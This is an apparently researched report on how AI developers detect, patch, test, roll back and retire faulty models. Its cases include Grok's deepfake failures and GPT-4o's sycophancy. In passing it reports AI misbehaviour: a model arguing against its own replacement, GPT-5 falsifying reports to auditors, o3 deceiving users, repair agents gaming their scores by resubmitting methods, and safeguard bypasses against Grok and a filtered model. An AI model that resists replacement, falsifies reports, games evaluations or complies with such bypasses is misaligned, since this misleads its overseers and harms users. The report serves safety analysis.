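In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests every time, which shows that much stronger safeguards were feasible.

The fall from 82% to 67% may not reflect an improvement. With so few requests, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The company also didn't say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. Of the 24 requests that produced no sexualised image, Grok described only seven as inappropriate. Others got no response, an error message or a picture of somebody else, which doesn't show that a safeguard blocked them.

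Given these rates, a single check also proves little. Desmarais reports that Grok refused Euronews's own request on 20 January, replying that xAI had blocked such images. If Grok still complied with two-thirds of such requests, it would refuse the other third, so one refusal would not be surprising.

After the restrictions, Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images, which mattered because pictures posted there reached a large audience at once. The reporters didn't test requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced neither. But two weeks after the announcement, the standalone chatbot still had a strong tendency to sexualise people without their consent.

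Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened an investigation on 15 January and published his findings in June. He recommended that xAI suspend Grok Imagine on X and in the standalone product until it could show that its safeguards worked. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI refused but agreed to supply quarterly reports and independent audits. Dufresne explained his reasoning as "press pause, fix the issue" and said a pause would give the company an incentive to act quickly, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

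xAI maintained that it had taken all reasonable steps. Dufresne said he was encouraged by its changes and by its promise to look for such images before anyone reported them, according to Anews' *Groks AI image generation tool violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). However, Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place* explains that the regulator considered the matter unresolved because nobody had demonstrated that the safeguards were effective.

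The company was still adding restrictions in October. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, announced new limits on the standalone chatbot, including measures to stop UK users from generating pornographic content. Ofcom had also found that some people could still reach pornography on X without verifying their age, a gap the company has since closed, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

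Dufresne's proposed suspension suited the harm better than xAI's series of patches. A victim can't recall an image that has spread, and the company could have suspended one feature while the rest of Grok stayed in service. The main drawback is that a suspension would also have stopped harmless editing, a modest loss for a few weeks, especially with other image tools available. xAI could have avoided most of the later dispute by testing every route to the feature, publishing the failure rates, and reopening each route only when its rate was low enough.

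### Signs that patching is failing

One bypass doesn't mean that a developer should give up on patches. Three patterns over several rounds are more worrying.

When the same fault keeps returning through new wordings, longer conversations or another part of the product, the developer should record how much expert time each new bypass takes. If that time rises from ten minutes to seven hours, the patches are getting stronger. If it is still ten minutes after three patches, the developer is probably blocking individual prompts without fixing the cause.

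Each patch makes the model refuse more harmless requests, and these refusals add up when several patches apply to the same request. If ten patches each refuse 2% of the harmless requests that reach them, a harmless request that has to pass all ten has about an 18% chance of being refused, which testing each patch alone would not show.

A new patch can weaken an old one, which is called interference. This can easily happen when a developer responds to complaints about over-refusal by making the model more willing to answer, which brings back the fault the old patch fixed. Canesse and colleagues tested patches in isolation and named interference between them as a problem for future work. Until researchers have better methods, a developer should rerun the tests for every earlier fault after each new patch. This work grows quickly, since ten patches have 45 possible pairs.

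An invented example shows how the three patterns can appear together.

| Round | Harmful variants that still succeed | Harmless neighbours refused | Expert time to find a bypass | Earlier faults that return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 20 minutes | None |
| 2 | 8% | 14% | 25 minutes | None |
| 3 | 7% | 29% | 20 minutes | One |

The third patch stops more harmful variants than any earlier patch, but only one more in a hundred than the second, and it makes the model refuse 15 more harmless requests in a hundred. It has also brought back an old fault, and an expert still needs only 20 minutes to get past it. A fourth patch of the same kind is unlikely to help. The developer should repair a deeper part of the model and, if the harm is severe, suspend the affected feature until that repair passes the same tests.

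## Estimating how fast a fix can ship

Even a robust patch doesn't help users until they receive it. If the invented supplement fault costs users $100,000 a day, each week of delay adds $700,000 to the damage. A developer can estimate the wait by dividing it into five stages.

- Detection lasts from the first harmful answer until someone at the company recognises the problem.
- Diagnosis finds the part of the product that causes it.
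- Building produces the new prompt, classifier or checkpoint.
- Testing checks that the fault has gone and that the fix has broken nothing else.
- Rollout delivers the fix to every user.

Developers can easily underestimate how long detection and rollout take. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 went live at about 11 PM Pacific time, according to the xAI statement that Engadget reproduces, and the company noticed the bad replies the next morning.

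Rollout can take months when other companies host the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. That was a routine retirement. An urgent fix would presumably roll out faster, but the developer would still have to arrange it with each host. Customers whose software is set to use one fixed version also keep the fault until they switch or the developer withdraws that version.

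### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has published dates for most of these stages in one case. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

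OpenAI blamed the combined effect of several training changes. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that its reward signals rate highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more simply that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

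Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It sided with the users over the testers, and later called that the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What it fixed |
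|---|---|---|
| 24 to 25 April | Released the update | – |
| 26 to 27 April | Watched early usage and feedback, and concluded that the behaviour was wrong | Nothing yet |
| Late on 27 April | Edited the system prompt | Much of the harm, by OpenAI's account, but not the tendency in the weights |
| 28 April | Began a rollback to the previous version | The tendency, for each user who moved to the old version |
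| About 29 April | Finished the rollback after around 24 hours | The tendency, for all ChatGPT users |

The episode lasted about four days from the end of the release, and detection took roughly half of that. A release test for sycophancy would therefore have saved more time than a faster rollback. OpenAI said it spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

The rollback was quick partly because the previous version had already served millions of people, so it needed little new testing. But the rollback also removed the update's improvements, and it left the training process unchanged, so the next update could have had the same problem. To prevent that, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user ratings are good. The company gave no rate of sycophantic answers before or after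 either step, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt edit achieved alone.

### How long each kind of fix takes

Researchers have tried to make patches that are stronger than a prompt edit but almost as quick to ship. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, developed a learned prefix, a short block of numbers placed before the user's words. It works like a system prompt, except that training sets the numbers instead of a person choosing words. The model's weights don't change.

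The training needs a safer model to imitate and has two steps.

1. Collect the safer model's answers, and train the prefix until the original model gives similar ones.
2. Pair safe answers from the safer model with harmful answers from the original to the same prompts, and train the prefix to favour the safe ones.

The first step alone kept the text fluent but did little for safety. The second alone made the model safer but damaged its fluency.

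The table gives the share of difficult prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in 25 tries.

| Model | No patch | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The written instruction, "Generate safe responses," barely helped, which shows that a prompt edit can be fast but weak. In another test, on 320 harmful requests, the prefix cut harmful answers from about 70% to zero on three models. However, the study's main side-effect checks measured fluency and general knowledge, not refusals of harmless requests.

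Training the prefix for Llama-2-7B took about 1.7 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), compared with about 96 for the safer model. Arif and colleagues conclude that a developer could ship such a patch within hours of discovering a fault. This is a projection from training time and assumes a safer model already exists. A developer that had one and ran its own servers could often switch users to it instead. The prefix makes more sense for a company that has to repair many different models, or models that run on customers' own devices, because the file is only 4.71 MB.

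Training speed is also a weak reason to prefer the prefix. Fine-tuning a small add-on to the model with the same data took 2.0 to 2.3 hours and worked as well or slightly better. The closest figure for a leading commercial model comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which an AI agent took about 60 hours to find training examples that repaired much of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8.

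| Fix | Best available evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Hours (GPT-4o, once OpenAI had recognised the problem) | Detection |
| Rollback | About a day (GPT-4o) | Detection, and testing if the old version is no longer in use |
| Classifier | At most 19 days (Fable 5, from suspension to return) | No published figure found for building alone; the 19 days include waiting for the US government |
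| Learned prefix | 1.7 GPU-hours of training | Everything except training |
| Corrective fine-tuning | 2 hours of training for a small model, 60 hours of search for a leading one | Final testing and rollout |
| New round of post-training | About ten weeks between major GPT-4o updates | No published lead time found |
| New base model | One or two major releases a year, according to Arif and colleagues | No published lead time found |

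The last two rows give the time between releases, which is only a rough guide to how fast a fix can ship. A developer may work on several updates at once, so each could take longer than the gap between releases, while an emergency might speed one up. The ten-week figure is based on OpenAI's statement that it released five major updates in the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024.

### Why testing sets a minimum

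More engineers and computers can speed up building, but testing for a rare fault requires a minimum number of trials. If a model fails at rate p, the chance that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a developer needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. It therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 uses.

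Testing time depends on how long each trial takes. The table assumes that a developer can test ten single replies a second or run 1,000 one-hour agent tasks at once, but both figures are made up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Single replies | One-hour agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 minutes | 30 hours |
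| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 hours | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3.5 days | 125 days |

A fix that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. Even a fix with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the target of 1 in 100,000, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. At 1 in a million, the chance is 26%. After one failure, the developer needs about 474,000 trials in total to make the same claim. The developer should therefore plan for a longer test or aim for a fix much better than the target.

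Grading mistakes add more time. If an automated grader catches only 80% of failures, the developer needs 375,000 trials instead of 300,000. If the grader also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers, people have to check about 375 false alarms.

A developer can shorten the wait in two ways. The first is to use the sampling method of Angell and colleagues, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to estimate the risk of a single query, though the developer would still have to cover many different queries. The second is to release the fix to a small share of users and count failures in service. If a product has a million relevant conversations a day, a release to 1% of users would provide 300,000 trials in 30 days, and a release to 10% would provide as many in three days. But real people would suffer any failures, so this is a poor way to test a fix for a deadly fault.

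Extra trials also can't reveal a fault that the test doesn't measure. OpenAI tried the April update on real users before its full release, but it looked at ratings and usage, which didn't expose the model's flattery because users liked it.

### When fixes fail their tests

A failed fix must return to the building stage, so the number of attempts can matter as much as how long each one takes. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. et al., 2026) studied this with an automated system that updates the instructions and filters around a model in rounds of four steps.

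1. Run the model on test prompts and collect its failures.
2. Have another model read up to eight failures and propose one change.
3. Reject the change if it breaks fixed rules, for example by telling the model always to comply.
4. Test the change on separate prompts. Keep it only if harmful answers don't increase, refusals of harmless requests barely increase, and at least one of the two falls.

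In the first experiment, only two of 11 proposals were accepted. Five broke the rules and four failed the test, including two that would have increased harmful answers. At that rate, a developer would need five or six attempts for each accepted update. If each attempt took two days to build and test, an update would take about 11 days.

The two accepted updates, both meant to reduce over-refusal, may also have done harm. With the updates, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the system had used to develop them, answered 2.7% of harmful requests, up from 1.3% with the original instructions. On GPT-5.3-Codex the rate rose from 5.3% to 10.7%. The samples were small and the differences could be chance, but the test in step 4 used only about 90 harmful prompts, and by the 3/p rule a clean result would show only that the failure rate is below about 3.3%.

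A small test can also reject good fixes. Khan and colleagues later wrote four redesigns themselves, and all four failed, one of them because Haiku gave a single extra harmful answer. On 290 new prompts, that redesign cut GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of harmful answers to zero, compared with 1.9% for the version the researchers had kept. They rightly didn't reverse the decision after a single run, but they would have needed a much larger test to tell good updates from bad ones reliably.

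### Automated repair

AI agents can now carry out much of the building stage. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some bypasses with little human help. Chen and colleagues studied ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each one, they ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents in parallel for up to 48 hours.

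1. An agent reads a summary of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitoring model checks the code for cheating, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the result and rejects it if general abilities have clearly declined.

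The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closes:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, raising an honesty score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from experienced human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents because the researchers had at most eight hours and one attempt each, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

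The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 is the most relevant to a commercial developer. It used a checkpoint that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tested over 50 sets of training examples and rejected any that clearly worsened one of the ten failures or made the checkpoint refuse harmless requests more often. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 chose this set using the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive further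 reinforcement learning.

Automated repair will probably lead developers to withdraw whole products less often when a fault is well understood, comes from post-training, and already has good tests. A developer that can build a candidate fix in three days instead of several weeks has less reason to withdraw the model for good.

There are several reasons to expect only a modest effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Methods trained against a single benchmark didn't generalise, so a developer who discovered a new fault would first have to build several different tests for it. Even with good tests, some faults are hard to repair. In two runs on sycophancy, the fault that GPT-4o had, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Building fixes faster also doesn't reduce the 300,000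 trials needed to check for a one-in-100,000 failure, and fine-tuning may only hide dangerous knowledge learned in pretraining.

Automated repair may even lead developers to retire individual checkpoints more often. Each repair produces a new checkpoint, and if new ones become easy to make, a developer has less reason to keep an old one with a known fault.

### Limiting use while the fix is under way

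A partial restriction that starts early can prevent more harm than a faster fix. Suppose a model causes r failures a day. The developer restricts the affected use after t₁ days, which prevents a share c of the failures, and ships the full fix t₂ days later. Then

total failures = r × (t₁ + (1 − c) × t₂)

A hypothetical fault that causes 1,000 failures a day and takes 20 days to fix will cause 20,000 failures if there is no restriction. Halving the time to a fix reduces the total to 10,000. If the fix still takes 20 days but a restriction prevents 80% of failures from the third day on, the total is 1,000 × (2 + 0.2 × 18) = 5,600.

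OpenAI's prompt edit was a restriction of this kind, since it reduced the harm a day before the rollback could finish. A developer can also turn off one feature, send risky requests to an older model, or limit access to approved customers. It should choose a restriction that it can start quickly and that prevents most of the harm, even if the restriction is too crude to keep permanently.

When harm is permanent, how soon protection starts matters most. The drug fault in the invented example had a 13% chance of killing someone within 14 days. If the assistant stopped answering questions about drug combinations after one day, that chance would fall to about 1%. The restriction would also block correct drug warnings, so the assistant should direct users to a pharmacist in the meantime, and the restriction should end as soon as the fix passes its tests.

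### The danger of a rushed fix

Skipping tests saves time but can let through a fix that brings back an old fault or creates a new one. When Arif and colleagues trained a toxicity patch further to reduce gender bias, the share of prompts that got a toxic answer rose from 43% to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first training. When they averaged two separately trained patches, the share rose to 100%.

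Khan and colleagues found that a fix for over-refusal can make a model less safe. When their filter detected no sign of harm, their system told the model so and instructed it to complete the task. But the filter missed disguised attacks, so the model received the same instruction with harmful requests. On such attacks, Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 16% of harmful tasks, compared with none when it had no added safeguards. Rewording the instruction brought the rate back to zero.

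How much testing a fix needs depends on how fast the developer can undo it. Suppose a patch would cut a fault from 1,000 failures a day to 100, and testing it takes five days. Waiting for the test results would allow 4,500 extra failures. Suppose also that the untested patch has a 20% chance of introducing a new fault that causes 5,000 equally serious failures a day. If the developer needs five days to notice the new fault and reverse the patch, shipping early would add an expected 0.2 × 5,000 × 5 = 5,000 failures, so waiting is slightly better. If the developer needs one day, shipping early would add an expected 1,000 failures, so it is better than waiting.

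This is a good argument for releasing a prompt edit after brief tests, if the developer monitors it closely and can restore the old prompt within minutes. The argument is much weaker for a new checkpoint that many other companies host. It also fails when the new fault could cause harm that undoing the patch would not reverse.

### Whether outsiders can tell what changed

Customers and regulators often have to rely on a developer's word that a fix has shipped. OpenAI admitted that it didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes said too little. Abraham and Bucknall call a change that noticeably affects a model's behaviour without public disclosure a "silent update". They examined the public disclosures of nine companies that offer their own models through an API.

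| What outsiders can find | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| A public list of changes | 8 |
| Safety test results with numbers | 7 |
| Documentation on how to request one fixed version | 5 |
| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to check that the model in service is the one tested | 0 |

A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used one API name for ten documented releases over 19 months. Even if the model version stays fixed, a company can change the system prompt or a classifier around it without changing the name.

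One person scored public information for the study, and a co-author checked the scores. The study measured what companies disclose, so it doesn't show how often they make silent changes or how carefully they track versions internally. It does show that better disclosure is feasible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can confirm they are using the same version as before.

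Outsiders could run their own tests instead, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict or could discourage benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, and a duty to disclose changes to prompts and classifiers as well as weights.

Until such rules exist, a developer can help by publishing the date of each fix, the part of the product it changed, and the failure rates before and after. Customers should rerun the prompts that exposed the fault, although few can run enough trials to check for rare failures. A customer that runs 300 trials without a failure can confirm that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, but has to trust the developer about anything rarer.

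## Checking that a tested replacement exists

Withdrawing a model reduces harm only if users then do something safer. Most of them will move to whatever the developer offers next, often automatically and on the same day. A serious fault in that replacement would affect as many people as one in the old model did. Before withdrawing a model, the developer therefore needs to know where users will go and how well that option performs.

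### The previous checkpoint, a newer model, a smaller one, or none

The previous checkpoint is usually the quickest replacement, because customers' software already worked with it, but it may share the fault. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update had made it sycophantic. Over three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the latest GPT-4o still scored 0.145 for sycophancy in safety tests, while its successor, GPT-5, scored 0.052 (lower is better). A rollback can remove the worst of a behaviour but leave a milder form in service. Some tendencies also persist across several generations of models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and Anthropic notes that previous models had done the same.

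A newer model has often had more safety work, but its new training data and methods can introduce new faults. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns even though it was newer than the models in service. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* compares GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. In one test, the model had to report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported false values in 3% of runs, and in 21% when its instructions stressed the goal more strongly, compared with 0% and 1% for o3. On other tests, o3 was more deceptive. In OpenAI's own coding tests, it deceived users in 47% of cases, compared with 17% for GPT-5. A developer that replaced o3 with GPT-5 would probably have reduced deception overall but increased one dangerous kind, the falsifying of reports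 to auditors.

A smaller model is cheap to run and may lack a dangerous ability. It may also already be in use, as when ChatGPT switched GPT-5 users to a "mini" version after they reached their usage limits. Smaller models can answer fewer factual questions correctly, so it matters whether they decline the ones they can't. OpenAI tested two of its small models on short factual questions without web search. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer most of the rest. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Despite similar shares of correct answers, o4-mini would be a far worse replacement for a health assistant because it gave many more wrong ones.

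A developer can also retire a model without offering a replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the Sora 2 video models for removal from the API on 24 September 2026 with no recommended substitute. This is easier to accept for a video generator than for software that a hospital relies on. It makes most sense when the model's harm is severe and people can do the work themselves for a while.

### What a replacement has to pass

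A replacement should pass three tests before users move to it.

1. Harm test. Run the evaluation that exposed the old model's fault, with the same prompts, grader and definition of failure.
2. Search for new harms. Run the full set of safety tests, including those for every earlier fault, and have skilled people look for problems that no test covers.
3. Task test. Run the work that users depend on through both models, and compare the results.

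The developer should run all three on the complete product, with the system prompt, tools and classifiers that the replacement will have in service.

The harm test can make the replacement look safer than it is, because the developer collected many of the prompts from the old model's failures. Suppose two models each mishandle 2% of medical questions, and their failures are unrelated. On 200 questions that the old model got wrong, the old model fails almost every time, while the replacement fails about four times. The replacement looks about fifty times safer, although it is no safer. To avoid this, the developer needs new prompts from ordinary use, and it should spend as much effort looking for the replacement's failures as it spent looking for the old model's.

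A search for new harms can flag a replacement that is no worse than the original model. If a developer compares two equally safe models in 20 independent categories and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The developer should therefore repeat the test with new prompts in any category where the replacement looks worse.

OpenAI advises API customers to test a replacement by running representative requests on it and the old model, then comparing the answers, speed and cost. A model's developer can't test every customer's application, but it can ask customers with safety-critical uses for sample tasks. These tasks should include several languages. One thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum is about a newer voice model that performed worse than an older version in languages other than English.

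If a replacement fails the harm test or has an equally serious new fault, the developer should restrict the old model or offer no replacement. A replacement that fails only the task test may still be good enough when the original harm is severe and permanent. For a milder harm, the developer can patch the old model and keep it in service while improving the replacement.

### Whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o

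GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, and OpenAI published a detailed comparison of the two. The table gives results for the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, which OpenAI describes as GPT-4o's successor. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations | 0.145 | 0.052 |
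| Wrong answers to short factual questions, without web search | 52% | 47% |
| Unsafe answers when a prompt used a known bypass: | | |
| – non-violent crime | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| – violence | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| – abuse, disinformation and hate | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| – sexual content | 3.9% | 3.3% |

GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than the model it replaced. OpenAI rewarded it during training for scoring well on a sycophancy measure, so it may do better on a similar test than in real use. But early measurements on live traffic also found 69% less sycophancy toward free users and 75% less toward paying users. The two models resisted known bypasses about equally well.

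GPT-5 was worse in other areas. On difficult conversations modelled on real use, it gave significantly more unsafe answers involving threatening hate and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation answers to be of low severity. It was also worse at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI attributed a drop in performance on sexual content involving minors to noise because the drop was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak reassurance in such a serious category, and a larger test would have been better.

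The system card didn't include tests for emotional dependency or mental distress, which mattered for GPT-4o's most attached users. OpenAI said it was still developing them. In October 2025, it published results for an updated GPT-5, which clinicians had compared with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

| Subject of the conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
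| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 507 |

The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results also don't apply to the GPT-5 that users received in August. On OpenAI's automated tests, a mid-August version met the company's standards in 77% of difficult conversations about suicide and 50% of those about emotional reliance, compared with 91% and 97% after the update. OpenAI gave no GPT-4o scores alongside these results, so they don't show whether the August replacement improved on GPT-4o.

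An outside test suggested that GPT-5 was no safer than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. DIGIT reports that GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 replies (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%). If the replies were independent and the models equally safe, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The group also found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but continuing is harmful only if the model then says something harmful. Futurism reports that OpenAI said the study didn't reflect the improvements it made in early October.

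MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that the group blamed the increase on a new training method called safe completion. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse, but it trained GPT-5 to help as far as it safely could. OpenAI credits this change with significant improvements on requests about crime. Both claims may be right, because a partial answer can be safer than a full one when a request is ambiguous, but worse than a refusal when a user in crisis asks about self-harm.

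In August 2025, OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but had not shown that it was safer for users in distress. By late October, OpenAI had evidence that an updated GPT-5 responded better to these users than GPT-4o did.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could keep the model. Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). He also promised ample notice (Nairametrics, *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13*, 2026).

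OpenAI then changed the replacement to suit users who missed the original. It made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes OpenAI's claim that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Sycophancy was the right thing to test for, because making a model more agreeable could bring back the fault the replacement was meant to fix.

In September OpenAI began testing a partial replacement. When a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could send individual messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model and then return to the model the user had chosen. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The routing kept GPT-4o available for creative writing and took it out of some of its riskiest conversations, if the router detected them.

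On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers kept access until 3 April in custom assistants they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

GPT-4o remained in the API, though OpenAI removed one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, on 17 February. In October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last two main text versions on 14 January 2027, 11 months after removing the model from ChatGPT.

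#### OpenAI's reasons and the 0.1% figure

OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now offered the warmth and creative support that GPT-4o's users had asked for, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and retiring old models let the company concentrate on the ones most people use. OpenAI did not say in the announcement that GPT-4o was unsafe.

Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Futurism puts it at hundreds of thousands, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI didn't publish how many people that was.

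The 0.1% figure is also a share of all users, including those who couldn't choose GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. A daily count also misses people who used the model once or twice a week. Most importantly, it doesn't show how much anyone depended on GPT-4o, since it counts someone who asked for recipes the same as someone who talked to it for hours about chronic pain.

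#### The safety motive that others reported

*Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, gives another reason. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI officials had described it in internal meetings as partly a safety measure. The officials reportedly found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* adds that a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT, though the suits concerned ChatGPT as a whole rather than GPT-4o alone.

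The account is plausible. OpenAI had already built a router to direct sensitive messages away from GPT-4o, and 15 days is short notice for a model whose users had been promised plenty of notice. Leaving GPT-4o in the API for another 11 months is harder to explain on safety grounds. API customers mostly build their own products, so OpenAI may have thought the danger came from long personal conversations in ChatGPT. But some of those products may be companion chatbots, whose users would face the same risk.

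Safety was probably one of several motives, though the evidence is second-hand. If it was, OpenAI should have said so, because companies still running GPT-4o through the API needed to know.

OpenAI had a stronger case for retiring GPT-4o in February than in August, because the October results showed better handling of people in distress. But those results came from clinicians' tests of an update to GPT-5, and by February most ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI later transferred old GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models. On 11 March it also retired GPT-5.1, which it had presented as an improvement based on GPT-4o users' feedback. When replacements change this often, a developer has to repeat the tests for each one.

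### What users lose

Some losses are technical, since requests to a retired model will fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, the office automation service Make told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using those models would stop with an error.

Moving an application to a replacement model may take more than changing the model's name in the software. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Opus 4.1, but Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject requests that change the "temperature", a setting that controls how varied the answers are. An application that adjusts the temperature will therefore still fail if only the model's name is changed.

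Customers who fine-tuned a model can lose more, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they came from. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and even existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. GPT-4o leaves the API eight days later, so a company that hasn't started fine-tuning a replacement by 6 January will have to find another way to get the behaviour it trained.

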